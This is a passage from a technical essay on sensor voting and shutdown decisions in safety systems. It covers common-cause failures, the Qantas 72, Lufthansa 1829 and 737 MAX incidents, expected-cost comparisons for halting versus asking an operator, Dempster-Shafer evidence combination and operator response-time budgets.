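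Laskowski reports that most large continuous plants prefer 2oo3 because shutting down and restarting are so dangerous. But 2oo3 takes a lot of hardware. In his example, a unit with four flow measurements, each corrected for temperature and pressure, could need 36 transmitters. Instruments that measure flow, temperature and pressure together would cut this to 12, though a fault in one could then affect three measurements.

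These formulas also assume that failure rates are constant, that every test finds every fault, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. Real tests are less thorough, so the results are probably too optimistic. The most important assumption is that transmitters fail independently. It leads to a figure of one spurious trip every 73,000 years, which is not believable for real equipment.

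### Failures that sensors share

A common-cause failure makes several sensors fail or read wrongly at once, and no voting rule can correct an error that all of them share. On the vessel, A, B and C might all connect through one narrow pipe that becomes blocked. A technician might calibrate all three with the same faulty gauge. Three transmitters of the same model may also share a design flaw.

In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France after technicians had rinsed it without properly protecting its sensors. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that water got into two of the sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and froze at altitude. French investigators mainly blamed the crew's improvised flight checks, but the same rinse had jammed two sensors meant to back each other up.

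Engineers usually model shared failures by assuming that a fixed share β of all failures hits every sensor at once. That share behaves like a single transmitter with a failure rate of βλ, so Kenexis adds βλ*T*/2 to the failure on demand for 1oo2 and 2oo3. The extra rate of spurious trips for 2oo2 and 2oo3 is βλ<sub>s</sub>. If β is 5%, these come to

0.05 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0005 on demand

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 spurious trips a year

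| Rule | Failure on demand with 5% shared | Spurious trips a year with 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00063 | 0.10 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |

Shared failures now account for 79% of the missed hazards under 1oo2 and 56% under 2oo3. They account for nearly all spurious trips under 2oo2 and 2oo3, so the interval between spurious trips falls from tens of thousands of years to 400 years. Kenexis notes that designers often assume a repair takes 72 hours instead of 8. Assuming 72 hours would multiply the independent part of the 2oo3 spurious trip rate by nine, but the independent part would still be only a twentieth of the shared part.

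The 5% is a guess, and Kenexis recommends 10% as a conservative figure for sensors. At 10%, the probability that 2oo3 fails on demand rises from 0.0009 to 0.0014. IEC 61511 ranks safety functions by this probability in tenfold bands called safety integrity levels, and the increase would move the sensors from level 3 to level 2 because the boundary is at 0.001.

Better transmitters increase the proportion of missed hazards that come from common causes, because the independent part falls with the square of the failure rate and the shared part only in proportion to it. The typical failure data in Kenexis' handbook imply about 0.005 unnoticed dangerous failures a year for a pressure transmitter, a quarter of the 0.02 used here. At that rate, with 5% of failures shared, common causes produce 83% of the missed hazards under 2oo3. Suyama's calculation leaves out shared failures and arrives at 1.3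 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for three sensors. If 5% of failures hit all three, the rate from shared failures alone would be almost 400 times as high. Suyama's fault test might not detect them either, since three sensors that fail in the same way can still take turns giving the middle reading.

A fourth identical transmitter would not reduce the 0.0005. Separate pipe connections, different calibration dates and different types of sensor would help more. Kenexis describes a tank with two level transmitters that measure pressure differences and vote 2oo2, plus a float that can trip the system alone. With the failure rates used here, Kenexis's method multiplies 0.02 by 0.01 to get 0.0002, which is lower than the figure for three identical transmitters with a 5% share. However, this assumes that the float shares no failures with the transmitters, and the float alone could cause a spurious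 trip every 20 years.

Past a certain point, improving the sensors also stops being the priority. Kenexis' typical figures for an air-operated ball valve imply a probability of failure on demand of about 0.005 with yearly tests, almost six times that of the three voting transmitters. Laskowski thinks engineers neglect valves and the other equipment that carries out the halt, which he says accounts for 85% of the effort.

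### What to do with a faulty sensor's vote

The designer has to decide how the system treats the vote of a sensor it has declared faulty. Suppose C fails a range check on the vessel, which runs on 2oo3. The system can count C's vote as a vote to halt, so one more from A or B is enough and the rule becomes 1oo2. It can also remove C's vote and still require two, so A and B must both vote to halt and the rule becomes 2oo2. Or it can remove C's vote and require only one, which again gives 1oo2.

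With A at 9.8 bar and B at 12.4 bar, the vessel halts under 1oo2 and continues under 2oo2. The outcome depends on a setting that an engineer chose years earlier, perhaps without much thought.

The figures favour 1oo2 if repairs are quick. While C is out of service, 2oo2 is about 30 times more likely than 1oo2 to miss a real hazard. Under 1oo2, the chance of a spurious trip during a 72-hour repair is

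2 × 0.05 × 72 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,200. If a spare part takes three months to arrive, this rises to 1 in 40, and how much that matters depends on what a spurious trip costs. Plants therefore usually need a repair deadline, together with rules on who may bypass a sensor in the meantime.

The designer should also check what happens if a second sensor fails. If every faulty sensor counts as a vote to halt, the second fault stops the vessel. If the system removes both faulty sensors' votes and still requires two, the remaining sensor can never stop the vessel, however high its reading. Kenexis' formulas would not be valid for this last setting, because they assume that after detecting a fault the system either halts, or raises an alarm and can still act automatically.

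Excluding a failed sensor from the vote also works only if the system keeps it excluded. A Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly near Perth in 2005 after two accelerometers had failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, Western Australia* (2011) explains that a software design problem caused the aircraft to treat input from one of them as valid.

### Qantas 72: false spikes that passed the filter

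That report is mainly about Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. Each of the aircraft's three air data units sent the flight control computers a reading of the angle of attack. The A330's stall protection used these readings and pushed the nose down if the angle was too high.

While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 started sending brief false values, or spikes, probably by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. Some spikes showed an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. The unit marked most of its false air data as valid, so the computers had to detect the spikes by comparing readings.

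The computers averaged sensors 1 and 2 and used the middle value of all three only as a check. The designers did this because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, and the middle value will be wrong too.

If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the gap lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. These rules dealt correctly with a sudden permanent change, a steady drift or a single spike.

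The weakness was that, when the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers took one new average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump. On Qantas 72, a first spike started the hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended. With sensor 1 at 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 at a normal angle of a few degrees, the average would be above 25 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down.

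The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and judged that the flaw met the certification requirement for rare hazards. Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the system without finding it. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels of each computer, which check each other's results, but both worked from the same specification. Using separate teams protects more against one team's programming errors than against a flaw in the shared specification, a kind of common-cause failure.

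Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold. According to ATSB (2011), the new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it also compares all three and rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate. Designers of other systems should test each filter with faults that repeat at intervals likely to get past it, especially intervals that match the filter's own timers.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors against a good one

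Airbus had recognised that two sensors with similar false values could outvote a correct one on the A330 and A340, but considered two simultaneous failures "extremely improbable". On 5 November 2014 it happened on a related aircraft, an A321 that had taken off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigators (BFU, 2015), sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other as the aircraft climbed through air at −35°C, and stuck at roughly 4.2 and 4.6 degrees.

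These angles were harmless at first. But the angle at which the A321's stall protection activates gets lower as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the aircraft climbed and sped up, this threshold fell below the frozen values. The protection allows an extra degree while the autopilot is on, so nothing happened until the copilot switched the autopilot off. The angle the computers were using was then 0.3 degrees above the 4.2-degree threshold, and the nose dropped.

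The copilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour to keep the aircraft level.

Sensor 3 was still working, but the computers used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as neither had failed a consistency check across all three. About a minute after the dive began, the gap between sensor 3 and the other two grew too large, and the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one giving a correct reading. The vote therefore did not cause the dive.

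The crew exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this, but nothing changed because the computers were no longer using that unit. After reviewing the three angles, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew then switched off unit 2. This put the aircraft into alternate law, without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

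A check for frozen readings might have caught this earlier. Sensor 1's reading had not changed for almost eight minutes before the dive, while the aircraft was climbing and changing speed. Such a check can give false alarms in smooth flight, but airlines had already searched their flight data for sensors that stayed constant when they should have varied. Airbus told crews to respond to a similar problem by switching off two of the three units. According to the US Department of Transportation, a later rule required airlines to replace certain angle of attack sensors and to test the heating of others.

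### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and no comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle of attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down automatically to prevent a stall, used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, attributes the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was MCAS's only source of data.

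The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after technicians installed the faulty sensor. Nobody fixed them because the defect report was incomplete. A few months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* reports that pilots on both flights struggled to control MCAS, and that the Indonesian committee called the system's design and certification "inadequate".

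Comparing the two sensors would not have shown which was right, but MCAS could have stayed inactive whenever they disagreed and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree. This 2oo2 rule suits MCAS because a false activation can crash the aircraft, while the pilots can usually manage without MCAS. For the pressure vessel's two transmitters, 1oo2 is the better rule because a false halt is fairly harmless and a missed one may be a disaster.

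Two sensors can share a fault and agree on a wrong reading, as the frozen sensors on the A321 did. Boeing therefore also limited what MCAS can do. A false angle of attack reading can now activate it only once, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

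## Working out which choice costs less

MCAS and the pressure vessel need different voting rules because mistakes do different amounts of harm in the two systems. A designer who can roughly estimate that harm can compare halting with continuing and work out when it is worth asking an operator.

### The expected cost of each choice

Five quantities describe a conflict like the one between transmitters A and B:

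- *p* is the probability that the overpressure is real, given that the transmitters disagree.
- *L* is the loss if the overpressure is real and nobody halts the vessel. If a relief valve would usually save the vessel, *L* is the average loss with the valve taken into account.
- *S* is the cost of a halt, including the restart.
- *m* is the probability that the operator fails to stop a real overpressure in time.
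- *f* is the probability that the operator stops the vessel when the pressure is fine.

The expected cost of a choice is its average cost over many such conflicts. Halting always costs *S*. Continuing costs *L* if the overpressure is real and nothing if it isn't, so its expected cost is *pL*.

If the system asks the operator, the operator may miss a real overpressure, which has probability *pm* and costs *L*. The operator may also stop a real overpressure, with probability *p*(1 − *m*), or stop a healthy vessel, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Either of these costs *S*. The expected cost of asking is therefore

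*pmL* + [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]*S*

Suppose that *p* = 0.02, *L* = $50 million, *S* = $200,000 and *f* = 0.2. Halting then costs $200,000 and continuing costs $1 million. If *m* = 0.1, which is HSE's figure for an operator in a well-designed system, asking costs

0.02 × 0.1 × $50m + (0.018 + 0.196) × $200,000 = $142,800

and is the cheapest choice. If *m* = 0.5, asking costs $541,200 and the system should halt by itself. The two choices cost the same when

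*m* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*S* ÷ [*p*(*L* − *S*)] ≈ 0.157

So asking is worthwhile only if the operator misses fewer than about 1 in 6 real overpressures. HSE's figure of 1 in 10 meets this condition, but a tired or overloaded operator might not. Asking costs less than continuing without asking unless the operator misses more than 96% of real overpressures.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a similar criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis considers only the accuracy of decisions, although speed may matter as much. Here, *m* covers both, because a correct decision that comes too late counts as a failure.

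### When the cheapest choice changes

Halting and continuing cost the same when *p* = *S*/*L*. For the vessel, *S*/*L* is 0.004, so continuing costs less than halting only if fewer than 1 in 250 conflicts involve a real overpressure. *S* is $200,000, *m* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.2 throughout the table.

| *p* | *L* | Halt | Continue | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $50m | $200,000 | $25,000 | $42,570 | Continue |
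| 0.002 | $50m | $200,000 | $100,000 | $50,280 | Ask |
| 0.02 | $50m | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $142,800 | Ask |
| 0.1 | $50m | $200,000 | $5,000,000 | $554,000 | Halt |
| 0.02 | $1m | $200,000 | $20,000 | $44,800 | Continue |
| 0.02 | $500m | $200,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,042,800 | Halt |

With *L* at $50 million, asking the operator is cheapest when *p* is between about 0.0009 and 0.031. This range includes the break-even point of 0.004, where halting and continuing have the same expected cost and an operator's extra information is most useful. If *m* rises to 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.0016 and 0.0064. It disappears when *m* + *f* reaches 1, because the operator is then as likely to stop a healthy vessel as an endangered one.

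Halting can also do harm. Let *r* be the probability that the halt or the restart causes an accident as costly as the overpressure. Halting then costs *S* + *rL*, and it beats continuing only when *p* is greater than *r* + *S*/*L*. If *r* = 0.01, halting the vessel costs $700,000. Asking the operator costs $249,800 if *m* is 0.1, and stays cheaper than halting until the operator misses 56% of real overpressures. If *r* is as large as *p*, halting costs more than continuing, however large *L* is.

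An aircraft taking off shows how quickly *r* can change. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the standard rule for an engine failure during the take-off run, which is that the pilot should brake below a speed called V1 and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. Braking becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up and less runway remains. Some aircraft also delay the fire bell after V1 until they have climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. Their designers have in effect chosen "continue" for that period, judging that asking the pilot would do more harm than good.

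Degraded operation can be compared in the same way. Suppose that cutting the vessel's feed for an hour costs $10,000 and removes 90% of the risk. The expected cost is $10,000 + 0.1 × $1 million = $110,000, which is less than that of any of the other three choices in the main example. Cutting the feed first and then asking the operator may be better still, because the pressure rises more slowly, which gives the operator more time and reduces *m*.

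### Estimating the probability that the hazard is real

Bayes' rule gives *p* by comparing how often real overpressures cause a conflict with how often false readings do. With the failure rates used earlier to compare voting rules, each transmitter has on average a 1% chance of being unable to detect an overpressure, and gives 0.05 false high readings a year. If a real overpressure occurs once every ten years, the yearly rates are

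real conflicts: 0.1 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.002

false conflicts: 2 × 0.05 = 0.1

*p* = 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.1) ≈ 0.02

The vessel has a conflict about once every ten years, so asking instead of halting saves about $5,800 a year, while continuing instead of halting costs about $80,000 more a year. A designer who is unsure about *m* could reasonably choose halting because it is simpler, but simplicity would not justify continuing.

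When sensors fail more often, a conflict can be weaker evidence of a real overpressure. Kohda (1983), in *Optimal Logic Structure of Safety Monitoring Systems with Two Failure Modes*, quotes failure rates for a sensor channel, from the process connection to the relay, that total 0.67 spurious and 0.347 dangerous failures a year. With monthly tests and the same rate of real overpressures, *p* falls to about 0.002, because nearly all the conflicts come from false high readings. Continuing then costs less than halting, and asking the operators costs less than either. But a plant with these sensors would have more than one conflict a year, and would probably do better to spend its money on new transmitters than on a better decision rule.

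The calculated *p* is an average over all conflicts of this kind, so an operator with extra information may have a much better estimate for this one. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recommends interpreting early signs of an accident by combining a risk analysis with a signal's rates of false positives and false negatives, but only in organisations that can pass on the information and react to true alerts.

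A third transmitter, C, can make it unnecessary to ask an operator. With the invented error rates used earlier, C misses 2% of overpressures and reads high 1% of the time when there is none. If C reads high, *p* rises from 0.02 to 0.67 and the system should halt. If C reads low, *p* falls to 0.0004 and the system should continue. Following C costs about $26,000 on average, compared with $142,800 for asking an operator who misses 1 overpressure in 10.

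Kohda proves a general result about such rules. The expected loss is

*C*<sub>1</sub>*PQ*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *P*)*Q*<sub>2</sub>

where *P* is the probability of a real hazard before anyone looks at the sensors, *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the system misses a real hazard and halts without one, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the losses from those two mistakes. If the sensors are identical and fail independently, and if an extra high reading never cancels a halt, the cheapest rule always has the form "halt if at least *k* of the *n* sensors call for it". The best *k* is the smallest number of high readings for which the expected loss from continuing is at least as large as the expected loss from halting.

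With the same error rates and a missed hazard that costs 250 times as much as a spurious trip, 1oo2 costs less than 2oo2 if *P* is above about 1 in 500. Among the rules for three transmitters, 2oo3 costs the least when *P* is between roughly 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 11. A designer with three independent transmitters therefore needs only a very rough estimate of how common overpressures are, while a designer with two needs a better one.

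### Proving safety or proving danger

Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Interdependence between safety-control policy and multiple-sensor schemes via Dempster-Shafer theory* (1991) distinguishes two policies for a plant when the evidence is too weak to establish whether it is safe. Under a safety-preservation policy, the plant runs only if the evidence shows that it is safe, while under a fault-warning policy, it stops only if the evidence shows that it is unsafe. *巨大システムの信頼性・安全性設計のための不確実性推論と情報制御* (1989), a summary in Japan's research grant database KAKEN, describes them as the type that proves safety and the type that proves danger.

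Safety preservation and fault warning give the same result when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is inconclusive, safety preservation halts the plant and fault warning lets it run. With two transmitters, 1oo2 voting works like safety preservation, since the vessel runs only while both readings are below the limit. 2oo2 voting works like fault warning, since the vessel halts only when both readings reach the limit. Safety preservation is therefore the natural choice for the vessel, and fault warning for MCAS.

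Voting treats each sensor's reading as a yes or no. Inagaki instead used Dempster-Shafer theory to combine evidence of varying strength, including reports from operators.

### Combining two contradictory sensors

In ordinary probability, a 30% chance that a component caused a failure implies a 70% chance that it didn't. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source leave part of its weight uncommitted. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) defines the belief in a claim as the total weight that supports it, and its plausibility as the total weight that does not contradict it. The probability of the claim lies between the two.

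Suppose that transmitter A puts a weight of 0.8 on "safe" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while B puts 0.8 on "unsafe" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. If the transmitters are independent, the weights multiply:

| | B: unsafe (0.8) | B: uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: safe (0.8) | Contradiction, 0.64 | Safe, 0.16 |
| A: uncommitted (0.2) | Unsafe, 0.16 | Uncommitted, 0.04 |

The rules for combining evidence differ mainly in how they treat the contradictory weight of 0.64. Dempster's original rule discards it and divides the other weights by 0.36 so they add up to 1. A later rule by Ron Yager adds it to the uncommitted weight. Suppose the designer accepts a claim if the belief in it is at least 0.4.

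| Rule | Belief in "safe" | Belief in "unsafe" | Uncommitted | Safety preservation | Fault warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Continue | Halt |
| Yager | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | Halt | Continue |

Both rows have the same readings, policies and required belief, but changing the rule reverses both decisions. With Dempster's rule, the cautious-sounding policy keeps the vessel running, because discarding the contradiction makes the evidence for "safe" look stronger than it is. Inagaki proves that the best rule depends on the policy, and that misapplying the theory can make a plant less safe.

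His proof uses a single formula that includes both rules. In the example, the belief in "unsafe" is

0.16 × (1 + 0.64*k*)

and so is the belief in "safe". Here *k* is a setting that the designer chooses, unrelated to the *k* in a voting rule. Setting *k* to 0 gives Yager's rule and setting it to about 2.78 gives Dempster's. The largest value allowed is 3.125, which gives a belief of 0.48 in each claim. A larger *k* raises both beliefs, so it leads to fewer halts under safety preservation and more under fault warning. The decision changes at *k* ≈ 2.3.

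Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure in the literature for choosing *k*. They report that Tanaka and Klir suggested in 1999 using experimental data, simulation or an expert's expectations about the application. People would then use their judgement at the design stage, where data are scarce, rather than during the conflict. This is reasonable as long as the expert understands what *k* does. Few people could say from experience whether *k* should be 2.2 or 2.4, but in this example the two values give opposite decisions.

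Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when sources strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson adapt a counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh in which one expert is 99% sure that component A caused a failure, another is 99% sure that component C did, and both give component B a 1% chance. Dempster's rule gives B a belief of 1, because B is the only explanation that neither expert excluded. Yager's rule gives B a belief of 0.0001 and leaves nearly all the weight uncommitted, which reflects the disagreement better but gives an operator no basis for choosing what to do.

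Neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's rule accounts for how rare overpressures are unless the designer adds that as evidence. With Yager's rule, the probability that the vessel is unsafe lies between 0.16 and 0.84, far above the 0.02 calculated from the failure rates. If the designer adds a prior probability of 1 in 100 as a third source, Dempster's rule returns the same 1 in 100, because the two conflicting readings have equal weight and cancel out. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the two sensors have equal error rates.

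Inagaki's formula also assumes that nobody knows which source is more reliable, but often somebody does. Suppose A's calibration is overdue, so the designer halves its weight on "safe" to 0.4. The belief in "unsafe" becomes 0.71 under Dempster's rule and 0.48 under Yager's, and the belief in "safe" is below 0.12 under both. The vessel now halts under either policy and either rule, whereas before the outcome depended on the choice of *k*. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach for Supporting Safety-Control Related Decisions* (Hasegawa and Inagaki, 1994) likewise concludes that the standard rules cannot always represent what operators know about their own system, and extends the theory to include that knowledge.

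### The safest rule and the cheapest rule

Itoh and Inagaki (1997) prove in *Optimization of Belief Revision for Safety-control of a Large-complex Plant* that a rule that is best for safety need not minimise the expected loss. In the vessel example, under safety preservation, Yager's rule halts the vessel at least as often as Dempster's and so prevents at least as many accidents. But if *p* is only 0.002, each extra halt costs $200,000 and prevents an average loss of $100,000.

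Itoh and Inagaki also studied how to update beliefs after learning a fact, such as that B has a broken wire. The best updating rule does not depend on the policy. *Evidential Theoretic Revision of Beliefs under a Mixed Strategy for Safety-Control* (Itoh and Inagaki, 1998) extends the analysis to a decision maker who sometimes follows one policy and sometimes the other. The best updating rule stays the same, but the best combination rule depends on the mix and on the evidence that arrives, so nobody can fix it in advance. This is a reason to look for a decisive fact, such as a failed wiring test, before putting much effort into weighing the contradictory readings.

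The alarm's design should also match the policy. An alarm panel can either announce faults or show a signal for as long as the plant is safe. Wang and Inagaki (1993) prove that the right pairing of panel and policy minimises the probabilities of missed and spurious trips at the same time. They compare ways of presenting signals and acting on them, whereas 1oo2 and 2oo2 differ in how many sensors must agree, so their result is consistent with the trade-off between missed and spurious trips in voting rules.

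Inagaki later used expected costs to work out who should decide. In his model of engine failures during take-off, alerts can be false, pilots can misread the situation, and they have one or two seconds to recognise an alert, decide and start braking. He concludes that authority should shift between the pilot and the automation as the situation changes, rather than always staying with one of them. In the terms used here, *m* and *r* both change during the take-off run, so the choice with the lowest expected cost changes with them.

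Inagaki and Itoh tested shifting authority in three simulators, two of a process plant and one of a take-off. According to KAKEN, this approach performed better under time pressure than always leaving the final decision to people. The results are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from simulators and from the researchers who had proposed the idea.

### Objections to deciding by cost

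The most obvious objection is that nobody knows *p* and *L* well. Kohda writes that the losses from accidents in large plants are becoming "impossible to estimate", although his method requires an estimate. Dempster-Shafer theory only partly avoids the problem. Rakowsky (2007) notes that its weights must be as precise as the probabilities in probability theory, and that it may need more of them. For ten possible faults, probability theory needs ten probabilities, while Dempster-Shafer theory could need a weight for each of the 1,024 subsets of those faults.

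However, the designer only has to know which choice costs least, and a range is often enough for that. Suppose *p* could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.05, *m* is 0.1, and the other figures are the same as in the main example.

| Choice | Cost if *p* = 0.001 | Cost if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Continue | $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Ask | $45,140 | $297,000 |

Continuing is never the cheapest choice in this range, so the designer can rule it out. The choice between halting and asking the operator depends on the designer's attitude to risk. Halting has the lowest worst-case cost, but it can cost $155,000 more than the cheapest choice, compared with at most $97,000 more for asking. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

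Rare catastrophes make the costs harder to compare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unstopped overpressures would also set off an explosion in the neighbouring town and cost $20 billion. The average loss *L* rises from $50 million to about $70 million, and asking is still slightly cheaper than halting. If the figure is 1 in 100, *L* rises to about $250 million and asking costs $541,800, far more than halting. The decision therefore depends on whether the figure is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and no plant has enough accidents to tell which.

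The designer can first set a limit on the risk, then compare costs only among the choices that meet it. A company might require that the chance of an unstopped overpressure be below 1 in 1,000 for each conflict. If *p* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.1, the chance when the system asks the operator is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, so the limit rules out asking even though it saves $57,200. The designer still has to estimate *p* and *m*, but no longer has to put a price on the destruction of a town. For hazards that can kill many people, this seems better than relying on expected cost alone.

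The formulas also treat *m* and *f* as fixed, but false alarms can change them. At the break-even point of *p* = 0.004, 249 of every 250 halts are false. Weather forecasters have the same problem, because their simplest rule is to warn whenever the probability of a storm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to the fable. The boy should warn the villagers even if the chance of a wolf is only 10%, so up to 90% of his warnings may be false. But the villagers stopped responding well before that. The paper shows that forecasters may do better with a higher threshold if people ignore warnings after false alarms.

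*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) therefore includes people's memory of earlier alerts when calculating the value of a warning system. On the vessel, if false alarms raised *m* from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost of asking would rise to $242,400 and halting would become cheaper. Automatic halts avoid this problem because they do not rely on anyone responding, though someone may still bypass them.

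The people who would suffer *L* may not be those who pay *S*. If insurance and limited liability leave the vessel's owner with only $1 million of a $50 million loss, the owner's cheapest choice is to continue, at an expected cost of $20,000, although the total expected cost is $1 million. Halting can also shift losses to others, as when a power station trips to protect its own equipment and its customers lose their supply. The mismatch also affects individual operators, who may expect blame for a false halt, as those at Tosco perhaps did after the grass fire.

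Including everyone's losses in *L* and *S* partly solves this problem. A regulator can require this, or can make the owner liable for all the damage so that the owner's calculation gives the same result. Neither measure is enough for neighbours who might be killed, because compensation cannot make up for their deaths and they may never have agreed to the risk. This is another reason to limit the risk to each person before comparing costs.

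## Judging whether operators can answer in time

The cost comparison used HSE's figure of 1 in 10 for the chance that an operator fails to stop a real overpressure, but that figure assumes a well-designed system. Before relying on it, a designer should check that the operator can notice the conflict, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in the time the process allows. Failing at any one of these steps is enough to prevent a timely response. For example, an operator might work out in three minutes that transmitter B is right, but then spend half an hour looking for someone with the authority to shut the feed, which keeps running in the meantime.

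### A time budget for the vessel

Suppose the vessel would rupture at 18 bar if its relief valve failed to open. If B's 12.4 bar is right and the pressure is rising by 0.2 bar a minute, the vessel will rupture in

(18 − 12.4) ÷ 0.2 = 28 minutes

The designer then adds up the minutes the operator needs. The figures below are invented, but a plant can measure its own in drills.

| Step | Using only the control room | Sending someone to read a gauge at the vessel |
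|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Work out which reading is right | 5 | 15 |
| Choose a response | 1 | 1 |
| Shut the feed and open the vent | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the pressure to stop rising | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 20 |

Both totals fit within 28 minutes. If the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute, the fastest rise the feed can cause, the vessel has only 5.6 minutes and neither total fits. Operators who respond from the control room alone have enough time if the pressure rises by no more than about 0.56 bar a minute. The trip to the gauge halves that limit.

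These are typical times, but *m* depends on the slow responses. Suppose half of all responses from the control room take longer than 10 minutes and one in ten takes longer than 20. If the times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve stretched towards long times), about 3% take longer than 28 minutes. Operators may also misdiagnose the problem however long they have. If they do so 10% of the time, *m* is about 0.13, below the threshold of 0.157 at which halting becomes cheaper. If operators had 23 minutes instead of 28, *m* would be right at the threshold. At 1 bar a minute, *m* is 0.87, so asking costs about $910,000 and halting costs $200,000.

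An earlier alarm gives the operator more time. If A froze at 9.8 bar and the true pressure then rose by 0.2 bar a minute, the gap between the transmitters would reach the deviation limit of 0.5 bar after two and a half minutes, at a true pressure of 10.3 bar. An alarm at that point leaves 38.5 minutes. Cutting the feed can also give the operator more time. If the pressure then rises half as fast, the operator has 56 minutes instead of 28, which is enough to send someone to the gauge.

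Nuclear designers often use a fixed rule instead. In many countries, a reactor's safety analysis gives no credit for operator actions in the first 30 minutes after an accident starts, so the automatic systems have to be sufficient on their own until then. Operators may still act sooner, but the design cannot depend on it. Some countries accept shorter times for simple actions in the control room, and actions elsewhere in the plant usually need longer. Under a 30-minute rule, the vessel would have to halt by itself because its 28 minutes would fall just short. The rule is crude because it treats easy and hard decisions alike, but it guards against designers being too optimistic when they estimate figures like those in the table above.

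### How much credit an operator earns

Layer-of-protection analysis is a simplified way of adding up the protection a plant has. The analyst takes the frequency of a dangerous event and multiplies it by the probability that each independent layer fails. If a real overpressure occurs once every ten years, the operator misses 1 in 10, and a trip with a single transmitter misses 1 in 100, the frequency of an unstopped overpressure is

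0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years, before counting the relief valve. This is only right if the alarm and the trip use different transmitters. If they share one, a single fault can disable both, and the figure is once in 1,000 years.

IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection that runs on the basic control system, where most alarms appear. HSE has a similar rule. If a designer claims that the operator fails less than 1 time in 10, the alarm and the operator become a safety-related system, which must meet safety integrity level 1 or 2. According to Control's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2013), a guide sponsored by the equipment maker ABB, level 1 corresponds to reducing the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Better alarm hardware does little to help reach level 1. If the hardware fails 1 time in 100 and the operator 1 time in 10,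 the two together fail 10.9% of the time, and perfect hardware would only lower this to 10%.

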